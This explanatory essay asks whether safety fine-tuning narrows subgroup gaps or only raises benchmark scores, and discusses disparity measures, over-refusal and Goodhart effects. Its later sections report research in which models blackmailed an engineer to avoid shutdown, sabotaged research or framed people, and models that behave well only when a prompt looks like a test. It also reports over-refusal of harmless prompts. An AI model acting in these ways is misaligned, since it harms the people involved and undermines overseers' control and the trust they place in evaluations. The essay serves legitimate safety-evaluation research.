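# Does targeted safety training close gaps between groups of inputs, or only raise the benchmark score?

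## The question and what is needed to follow it

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. The companies that release them train them to refuse some requests, such as those for hate speech or for help with a crime. But how often a model refuses depends on more than how harmful the request is. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) gives an example in which a model refused a request for stereotypes about Mexican people but answered the same request about French people with some common ones.

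That pair comes from a larger experiment. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 harmful requests, left a blank where the target's name would go, and filled the blank with each of 41 groups (genders, sexual orientations, religions and nationalities). They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded by newer models. In every model, Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among those with the fewest. Among religions, the models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. The differences were too small to rule out chance only for gender in GPT-4o. In roughly nine of ten attempts, an indirect attack that exploits the uneven refusals got Llama 3.1 70B to write hateful text about groups it had earlier refused to target.

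A developer who learns of a failure like this can train the model further on examples built to correct it, then run the test again. Such targeted safety training often improves the test score, but it is much less clear whether the model now treats the two groups more alike, or whether it has improved at all on groups that nobody tested.

### What a safety benchmark consists of

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, a judge and a score. Most of the prompts are requests that a model ought to refuse. The judge, which may be a person or another language model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The score is one number computed from the labels, usually the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, or the unsafe-answer rate. Many papers call this the attack success rate, and some report the defence rate, which is one minus it. A model that gives harmful answers to 30 of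 200 harmful requests has an unsafe-answer rate of 15% and a defence rate of 85%.

Benchmarks vary widely in size. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing ones, ranging from 100 unsafe prompts to more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about social bias. A language model judged the free-form answers to the other four benchmarks, because nobody can read tens of thousands of them by hand for every new model.

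Automatic judges make some distinctions more reliably than others. Khorramrouz and Levy compared their automatic judge with two human annotators on 500 answers. It was almost always right about outright refusals, but it often confused plain compliance with compliance that includes a disclaimer, both of which give the user the harmful text. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models from different families label the answers of 21 language models. The two judges largely agreed on how often a model refused harmless prompts, but differed substantially on how often it answered harmful ones harmfully. An unsafe-answer rate therefore depends on the judge, and a small difference between two groups of inputs may disappear with a different one.

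### How a model is trained towards one

Training towards a benchmark starts with prompts similar to the benchmark's, paired with the kind of answers the model should give. The test prompts have to stay out of the training data, or the model could pass because it has already seen them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) began with 2,500 harmful English prompts and expanded each into many variants across 44 languages. They set aside 500 of the original prompts and all their variants for testing.

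Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler of the two common training methods. The model sees a prompt and one target answer, and learns to imitate the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each next piece of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the text so far. For safety, developers combine ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

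Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It normally follows SFT, and a frozen copy of the model from that stage serves as a reference. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi$ for the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference. DPO then tries to increase this margin:

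$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Training pushes the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, and the pairs the model currently ranks wrongly get the most weight. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

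DPO trains on comparisons between answers, so it can change different things from SFT. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. SFT on 3,000 human-corrected examples made its refusals more fluent, but the model now also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut that to 11%, but it also removed the gain in fluency, and the judge rated about 95% of the refusals as low-quality Hausa. They attribute this to DPO only needing one answer to rank above another, which doesn't push the model towards good Hausa.

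DPO can widen the margin without changing anything a user would notice, because the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas in use the model writes its own answer from the first word. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, which still complied with harmful requests after each one. The paper warns against treating good training figures as a sign of success without checking the model's freely written answers.

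### Subgroups

A subgroup is a set of prompts that share some feature. It often corresponds to a set of people, but it does not have to.

Researchers have studied language more than any other feature. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts of one benchmark but answered unsafely 13.7% of the time when the prompts were translated. Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English, with an unsafe-answer rate of 13.0%, compared with 5.3% in translation.

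Even within a single language, dialect can affect how often a model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to respond to short texts about race, religion, gender and politics. When they phrased the instruction in African American English or Singlish (Singapore English), refusals fell to near zero. Because the texts were sensitive rather than harmful and the dialect instructions were artificial, the result does not show that speakers of these dialects can get dangerous help more easily.

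A third feature is the people a request targets, as in the Mexican and French case. Al Hasan and Biswas found the worst result for any group in Airavata, an Indian model, which gave harmful answers to 8.99% of prompts attacking people with mental disabilities. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak protection for disabled people in a test covering 16 minority groups.

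Finally, inputs differ in the situation they describe or create. A model may only be chatting, or it may have tools, which are functions it can call to do things like place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) looked at harmful requests that five models had refused in chat. When the models had tools, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, so the wording could explain some of this. But an experiment in *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the requests and the underlying model the same, and the refusal rate still dropped from 58% in a chatbot format to 3% in an agent format.

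A gap is a difference between subgroups in a stated rate. A subgroup is measured if a benchmark reports its result separately, and unmeasured if the benchmark omits it or includes it only in an average. A gap that involves an unmeasured subgroup won't show up in the results.

### Over-refusal and benign twins

A model that refused every prompt would never give an unsafe answer, but it would be useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2 refused a safe prompt asking where to buy a can of coke because it treated the question as a request for illegal drugs. With its original instructions, the model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

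Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Researchers detect it with benign twins, which are harmless prompts worded almost like harmful ones. "How do I kill a Python process?" (stop a running program) is the benign twin of "How do I kill a person?" A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill".

Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives harmful answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark while giving harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Training a given model, though, often does move the two rates in opposite directions. When Neuwinger and colleagues applied SFT to Olmo 3 7B, its unsafe-answer rate across languages fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its over-refusal on benign twins rose from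 2.7% to 28.4%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. Human raters endorsed only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked, often rejecting a label because the softened prompt still read as harmful.

### What "the training worked" can mean

Someone who reports that targeted safety training worked can mean that the benchmark score rose, that the gap between measured subgroups narrowed, or that unmeasured subgroups improved too. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The invented figures below show how the claims differ. They are unsafe-answer rates, so lower is better, and the benchmark covers languages A and B with equal numbers of prompts.

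| | Before | After training X | After training Y | After training Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A (measured) | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Language B (measured) | 40% | 35% | 12% | 12% |
| Language C (unmeasured) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Benchmark average (A and B) | 30% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Gap between A and B | 20 points | 30 points | 2 points | 2 points |

Training X improves the score, lowering the average by a third, but widens the gap. Training Y improves the score and nearly closes the gap, but does nothing for language C. All three claims hold only for training Z. Y and Z look the same in the benchmark's figures for A and B, because they differ only on prompts that the benchmark does not contain.

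Training Y resembles a result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which found that training on scenarios close to an evaluation lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without lowering it in separate audits. Training Z resembles a result from Brito and colleagues, who report a large gain for a group of inputs that they had left out of the training data.

### Four things that can happen to a gap

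If the unsafe-answer rate falls or stays the same in every measured subgroup, the gap can close because the worse-off subgroup improves, as language B does under training Y. This is presumably what most people mean when they hope for a narrower gap.

The gap can also close because the model refuses nearly every prompt. If training brought both A and B to 0% this way, the table would show perfect equality, and only testing benign twins in both languages would reveal the cause. A model can also look safe in a language because it can barely write it. Before any Hausa training, the model that Lemofouet and colleagues used already refused 100% of harmful Hausa prompts, mostly for this reason.

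The gap could also stay the same. If A fell from 20% to 10% and B from 40% to 30%, both would be safer but still 20 points apart, though the ratio between them would have grown from 2 to 3.

Lastly, the gap can widen while every subgroup improves, as with training X. Harmful requests in language B succeeded twice as often as those in language A before the training, and seven times as often after it.

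## What counts as a narrower gap

The invented training X increased both the difference and the ratio between the two languages, so the gap widened by either measure. Most real results are less clear. Successful safety training usually lowers the unsafe-answer rate in every subgroup, and as rates fall towards zero, the common measures of a gap tend to move in opposite directions. Whether the gap has narrowed can then depend on which measure a researcher picks.

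Before training, another invented model answers harmful requests unsafely 20% of the time in subgroup A and 40% of the time in subgroup B. After training, the rates are 2% and 8%.

### One result, several gaps

The difference between the two unsafe-answer rates, $p_B-p_A$, shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, but their ratio, $p_B/p_A$, grows from 2 to 4.

The odds of an unsafe answer are the number of unsafe answers for each safe one, or $p/(1-p)$. A rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, since there is one unsafe answer for every four safe ones. The odds ratio divides B's odds by A's:

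$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_A/(1-p_A)}$$

It grows from about 2.7 to 4.3.

When there are many subgroups, researchers often use the standard deviation, which measures how far the subgroups typically lie from their average. For $K$ subgroups with rates $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and mean $\bar p$, it is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

With only two subgroups, the standard deviation is half the difference between them, so it falls from 10 points to 3. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

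The worst-group rate, $\max_k p_k$, falls from 40% to 8%. It ignores A, so it isn't strictly a measure of a gap, but it reveals failures that a standard deviation can hide. A model that answers unsafely 2% of the time in 19 languages and 30% of the time in a twentieth has a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

| Measure | Before | After | The gap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 points | 6 points | narrower |
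| Ratio of unsafe-answer rates (B to A) | 2.0 | 4.0 | wider |
| Ratio of defence rates (A to B) | 1.33 | 1.07 | narrower |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 4.3 | wider |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 3 points | narrower |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.33 | 0.60 | wider |
| Worst-group rate | 40% | 8% | (not a gap) |

The difference between the groups shrank while the ratio grew because B's rate fell more in points and A's fell more in proportion. A's rate fell by 90%, or 18 points, and B's fell by 80%, or 32 points. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* describes the same pattern for disease rates.

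The two ratios in the table also move in opposite directions, even though they describe the same answers, because one counts unsafe answers and the other counts safe ones. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* warns of this problem for any binary outcome and recommends defining the outcome the same way throughout a comparison. The odds ratio avoids the problem because counting safe answers instead of unsafe ones only inverts the ratio.

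### What an equal effect would have looked like

Perhaps we could settle the dispute by asking whether the training helped both subgroups equally. It divided A's odds of an unsafe answer by 12.25, from 0.25 to about 0.02. The same effect would have reduced B's odds from 0.667 to 0.054, a rate of about 5.2%. B's rate ended at 8%, so by this standard the training helped B less than A.

Unfortunately "the same effect" has other possible meanings, and each gives B a different target.

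| If the same effect means | B should have ended at |
|---|---|
| the same percentage rise in the defence rate | 26.5% |
| the same fall in points | 22% |
| the same shift along a bell curve (explained below) | 7.1% |
| the same division of the odds | 5.2% |
| the same percentage fall in the unsafe-answer rate | 4% |

B did much better than the first two targets and worse than the other three. The target in points is not very meaningful here, because A began at 20% and could not have fallen 32 points, as B did.

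### Why differences shrink near 0% and 100%

The difference between two unsafe-answer rates can't be larger than the higher rate. Once B is at 8%, the two subgroups are at most 8 points apart, whatever the training did to their relative positions. This is a floor effect. A similar ceiling effect keeps two subgroups with rates above 95% within 5 points of each other.

The difference between two groups' rates starts to shrink well before the rates reach 0% or 100%. Suppose B's odds of an unsafe answer are always 2.67 times A's. If A's rate is 50%, B's is about 73%, a difference of 23 points. The difference is 20 points when A's rate is 20%, about 3 when it is 2%, and about 1 when it is 98%. (A small change in the logarithm of the odds changes the rate $p$ by roughly $p(1-p)$ times as much, and that factor is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.) So the difference in the worked example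 was expected to shrink. The same proportional cut in both groups' odds would have reduced it from 20 points to about 3, but the training reduced it only to 6.

Ratios, by contrast, can exaggerate small differences between low rates. Rates of 0.1% and 0.4% have the same ratio as 2% and 8%, but they differ by only three answers in a thousand, so a few extra prompts or a different judge could easily change the ratio. If A is zero, as it was for Olmo 3.1 32B in English, the ratio is undefined.

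### The dispute in health statistics

Health researchers have argued about this problem for decades, because death rates fall and vaccination rates rise for rich and poor alike. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) compared rich and poor families in 43 countries on child deaths, immunisation, and care during pregnancy and birth. They showed that the values relative and absolute measures can take both depend on how common the outcome is overall, and noted that researchers had not agreed on which measure is most meaningful.

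James Scanlan, an American lawyer, thinks nearly everyone measures gaps between groups the wrong way. In *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014), he imagines that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail a test. The examiners then lower the pass mark, leaving every candidate's score unchanged, until only 5% of the advantaged group fails. If scores follow a bell curve, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will now fail. The ratio of failure rates has risen from 1.85 to 2.60, the ratio of pass rates has fallen from 1.27 to 1.09, and the difference has fallen from 17 percentage points to 8. Scanlan argues that a measure that changes when only the pass mark changes cannot show whether the forces holding one group back have become stronger or weaker.

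Scanlan then imagines four employers, who hire 20%, 40%, 70% and 80% of applicants from an advantaged group, and 9%, 22.6%, 51% and 63.4% from a disadvantaged one. He derived all four pairs of rates from the same two bell curves, half a standard deviation apart, so there is no reason to suspect any employer of bias more than another. Yet the ratio of hiring rates makes the 20% employer look most biased, and the ratio of rejection rates exactly reverses the ranking. The difference in hiring rates makes the 70% employer look most biased, while the odds ratio makes it look least biased.

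Scanlan's own solution is to take a pair of rates and infer the distance between the bell curves that would produce them. That distance is $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. He concedes that one can rarely be sure the underlying curves have this shape, and that sometimes they clearly don't.

Suppose prompts vary in how strongly they draw out a harmful answer, prompts in B are stronger on average, and the model complies with any prompt above some threshold. Training that only raised this threshold would be roughly like changing the pass mark. If it brought A down to 2%, it would bring B down to about 7.1%. On this scale of prompt strength, the gap in the worked example grew only slightly, from 0.59 standard deviations to 0.65.

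This also matters for the equal-odds comparison. If B had ended at 7.1%, the odds ratio would still have risen from 2.7 to about 3.8. Scanlan (2008), in *Approaches to measuring health disparities*, pointed out that as an outcome becomes rarer, odds ratios move in the opposite direction from differences. So most of the rise in the odds ratio could come from the model becoming stricter across all groups. Whether B fell short by three points or by one depends on an assumption about the shape of the curves that can't be tested with two rates per subgroup.

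One reply to Scanlan is to agree on a convention. Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, treat the choice between absolute and relative terms, and between favourable and adverse events, as separate issues in measurement. By Scanlan's account, their report for US health statisticians recommended using relative differences in adverse outcomes throughout, for consistency. He objects that consistent use doesn't make a measure informative. He also found that the convention wasn't followed consistently even within one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An official there remarked that once vaccination rates reach 95% there is little room for disparities. But a study from the agency's centre for health statistics, which counted people without a regular source of care, found its largest black–white disparity in care on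 that measure, even though 93.5% of black patients and 96.9% of white patients had a regular source.

Another reply is that the choice depends on values. *When the technical is also normative* points out that one family of inequality indices stays the same if everyone's health improves by 5%, while another stays the same if everyone's health improves by the same absolute amount. On this view, choosing an index means choosing which change should count as neutral, and data cannot determine which one should. Scanlan calls this a fallacy, arguing that an employer can't be more biased in selecting people and less biased in rejecting them, so there must be one true answer, however hard it is to find.

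Scanlan seems right about questions of cause. If we want to know whether the training worked less well on B, a simple difference or ratio will mislead us unless we allow for the general fall in rates. But anyone whom unsafe answers could harm also has reason to care how many more of them B produces than A, whatever caused that number to change. If each subgroup contains 10,000 harmful requests, for example, B might have produced 2,000 more unsafe answers than A before the training and 600 more after it.

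### A fine-tuning study in which the measures split

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in real models. The study is about whether a model can answer survey questions as a member of a given group would, not about safety.

The study used 214 questions from the World Values Survey and the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore, divided into 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. A prompt told the model to respond as, for example, a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist. The correct answer was the one that subgroup had chosen most often. The study fine-tuned seven open models on 50 subgroups, with equal numbers of examples for each, and tested them on the other 48, which were combinations the models had not seen in training, such as an age group paired with a religion.

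Average accuracy on the unseen subgroups rose by 17.4 points, to about 62%. The model's error, measured as the distance between its answer and the correct one as a fraction of the question's scale, fell from about 0.27 to 0.17. This measure is finer than accuracy because small misses count less than large ones.

Tan and colleagues measured disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup values, divided by the highest. After fine-tuning, this normalised range fell from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy but rose from 0.280 to 0.336 for error. The coefficient of variation also fell for accuracy and rose for error. They conclude that accuracy is too coarse to show the harm, and that fine-tuning reduced errors disproportionately for subgroups that were already better off. They suggest that a model learns a subgroup's values more easily when those values fit its existing biases. Some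 of the detailed results support them. For example, Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy among the combinations of age and ethnicity, and gained the least.

There is a simpler explanation for much of the split, though. Both disparity measures are relative, and fine-tuning made correct answers more common and errors smaller. Under these conditions, Scanlan would expect relative gaps in success to shrink and relative gaps in failure to grow. The absolute gaps moved in the opposite directions. For combinations of age and ethnicity, using each subgroup's average over the seven models, the gap between the largest and smallest error fell from 0.081 to 0.070, while the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy rose from 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The absolute error gap narrowed in all three families of unseen subgroups, and the absolute accuracy gap widened in two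 of them.

Averaging over models first may hide wider gaps within single models. Still, the findings that fine-tuning widened the error gap and narrowed the accuracy gap both hold only on a relative scale.

### Equality by making someone worse off

Making the model worse for A can close the gap on every measure. If A's unsafe-answer rate rose from 20% to 40%, matching B's, the difference would be 0 and both ratios would be 1, but B would be no safer than before.

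Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that many fairness methods in machine learning do it, by making either the better-served groups or every group worse off. One of their examples is cancer screening, where equalising detection by missing more cancers in the better-served group achieves nothing worthwhile. A report that gives only the gap doesn't show which groups got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather set a minimum rate for every group, so that a system can comply only by improving results for the groups below it.

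The objection comes from political philosophy. Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited* that Derek Parfit aimed it at the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. That view seems to imply that things get better in at least one way when the better off lose something and nobody gains.

People sometimes value equal treatment for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, where every passenger's bag goes through the scanner even though some passengers pose less risk. Many people see that as fair and would object to a system that singled out riskier passengers. Likewise, if a company's model refuses to mock one religion but readily mocks another, followers of the second religion have a complaint that doesn't depend on how many insults the model writes.

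But the company need not answer the complaint by letting the model mock both. Someone can value equal treatment and still think it doesn't justify more abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar position from the philosophers Lazar and Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising its accuracy for others.

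How much equality matters also depends on what the subgroups are. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we can't say where principles of equality apply until we have said in what ways inequality is bad. When the subgroups are the people a request attacks, a gap means that the model protects some of them less than others. If the subgroups are instead languages, and the request is for help with a crime, the victim could be anyone, and a criminal can translate the request into whichever language works best. The worst-group rate then matters most, and it would not help if the other languages were just as bad.

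### What to report together

The most useful figures a paper can report are the unsafe-answer rates for each subgroup before and after training, with the number of prompts behind each rate. Readers can then calculate any of the measures above. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, reviews of health research usually recommend giving both absolute and relative measures, but many studies give only relative ones. Papers on safety training should give both the difference and the ratio, and note that both refer to unsafe answers. They should also give the worst-group rate, because neither the difference nor the ratio would expose levelling down. A standard deviation is a reasonable addition when there are too many subgroups to compare easily.

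A claim that the training had a smaller effect on one subgroup than on another also needs an equal-effect comparison, and the paper should name the scale. If the odds and the bell curve lead to different conclusions, as they nearly do for B, the data don't settle the question.

Finally, the same subgroups also need to be tested on benign twins, which are harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. A model that simply refuses more prompts in group B narrows the safety gap but opens a gap in usefulness.

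## How a safety score can rise while behaviour elsewhere does not improve

Even if a paper reports every figure recommended above and all of them are good, they describe only prompts like those in the benchmark. The model may be no safer on other kinds of prompts.

### The sceptic's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. A benchmark samples a narrow set of inputs.
2. Training rewards whatever raises the score on that sample.
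3. Some ways of raising the score are cheaper than making the model safer in general.
4. So a higher score, by itself, is only weak evidence that the model is safer in general.

A safety score that rises while behaviour elsewhere does not improve is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) trace the law to economic policy and apply it to language models, using the four kinds that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. In the regressional kind, a developer who trains twenty models and keeps the top scorer has partly selected for luck. In the extremal kind, a score that tracks safety among ordinary models stops tracking it among models with extreme scores. In the causal kind, the developer changes something that usually accompanies safety but doesn't produce it, such as how often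 the model apologises. In the adversarial kind, someone exploits the measure for other ends. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that symptoms alone don't identify the kind. Any of the four could produce a model that does well on a test and badly elsewhere.

Some benchmarks are narrower samples than others. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, contains 520 harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of these are nearly identical to another request in the set. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. By the same definition, 84% of HarmBench, another popular benchmark, is unique. The first premise is therefore plainly true of AdvBench and less obviously true of HarmBench, although even a varied benchmark covers few of the situations in which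 a model will be used.

In supervised fine-tuning, the benchmark score affects the model only through the developer, who tries several datasets and keeps the one that scores best. In reinforcement learning the influence is more direct, because the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

How weak is "weak evidence"? Let $G$ mean that the training made the model safer in general, $N$ that it helped only on inputs like the benchmark's, and $S$ that the score rose. Then

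$$\frac{P(G\mid S)}{P(N\mid S)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(S\mid G)}{P(S\mid N)}$$

Suppose general improvements raise the benchmark score 95% of the time and narrow ones raise it 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, a higher score multiplies the odds that an improvement is general by only about 1.06. Passing a different kind of test, which general improvements pass 70% of the time and narrow ones 10%, would multiply those odds by 7. A sceptic can therefore reject the benchmark as evidence of general improvement without claiming that the training failed.

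Everything then depends on how often narrow training succeeds, which is what the third premise is about.

### Four routes to a better score

A model can learn surface cues, meaning words and phrasings common in harmful prompts. This is presumably why Llama 2 refused to say where to buy a can of coke. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of alarming wording that real attackers would rarely use, and that ten models' refusals depended heavily on it. A model that relies on such cues may also fail to refuse a harmful request when it is translated into another language.

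Refusing broadly works on any benchmark that contains only harmful prompts, and it probably explains some of the improvement in Olmo 3 7B.

Training can also raise the score by teaching the model to produce qualities that the judge rewards but that have nothing to do with safety. Haq and Saldías cite research on reward models, which act as judges during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American Language, and often scored mainstream English higher. A model trained against such a judge could raise its score partly by steering conversations away from the dialect.

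Finally, a model can recognise that a prompt looks like a test and behave well in response. This needn't involve any intention to deceive. Artificial dilemmas resemble one another, and a model that has seen thousands of them in training can learn how to answer them without learning anything about real dilemmas. This explanation is hard to rule out because every test has some format.

These routes can overlap, but researchers can check for each separately by rewording the prompts, adding harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, changing the judge, or moving the same problem to a different setting. In the best-documented case of safety training on test-like data, researchers relied mostly on changing the setting.

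### Training against the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which it put language models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues then investigated why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was chat, while the test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. They think that without training for that situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

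The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Each scenario gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on scenarios similar to those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios, had a model respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or pieces of words) in which it did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The result was even worse when they selected transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in training. They think the preference model was poor at judging behaviour in such settings.

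Next they generated new answers by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best set of new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and enlarging that set to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

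Training on scenarios like those in the test almost eliminated the problem on the measure it targeted. But it brought no improvement on Anthropic's automated assessment, which checks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Data that looked much less like the test worked better. In this dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. The model has no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like data. Of the models compared, the one trained on advice also had the best score for overall misbehaviour in an older version of the automated assessment.

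| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite of each answer | – | 19% |

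This is good evidence for the sceptic's conclusion. Two models had nearly the same score on the test, one after narrow training and the other after training that carried over to other situations, and only a different assessment could distinguish them. It is awkward for the third premise, though. The training that generalised needed about a twenty-eighth as many tokens, so here the general lesson was the cheap one, at least in data. (Each advice answer went through more drafting, which has its own cost.)

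It is harder to say why the advice worked. Perhaps the model needs both good reasons and situations varied enough that it can't learn to apply those reasons in only one kind of situation. Using training data unlike the test can't be enough, because misbehaviour was still 19% without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Nor can ethical reasoning alone, since the best test-like data had plenty of it.

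The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training, in situations far from its own training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic designed and ran all of these tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on them does not guarantee safety.

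### Why the same examples can teach different lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on the right actions can fail because examples of good behaviour are compatible with many principles and do not show which one is intended.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics, differences that a test about cheese would not have revealed.

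The researchers then applied the method to scenarios like the blackmail test, using documents that explained why a model should not put its own survival first. Training on these documents and then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left misbehaviour at 48% and 14%. With far more data, this simpler method worked nearly as well in the second model, so the explanations may mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

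### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

Training on documents doesn't always help. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported mostly negative results from a similar idea. Midtraining is extra training on documents, done after a model's initial training on vast amounts of text and before the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about fictional AIs that choose the right action when they could misbehave, the second on as many documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect of the documents.

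OpenAI tested the models on questions and tasks increasingly unlike the training documents. On the multiple-choice questions the documents were based on, the version trained on documents about good AIs did best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a safety textbook. On five of seven chat tests, the good-AI and bad-AI versions scored about the same. The good-AI version did better on a blackmail test, but the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither set of documents, so perhaps training on any documents about AI safety helped. On tests with tools, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

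A developer who saw only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the documents worked. The effect was real and nobody had gamed the test, but the effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the training data.

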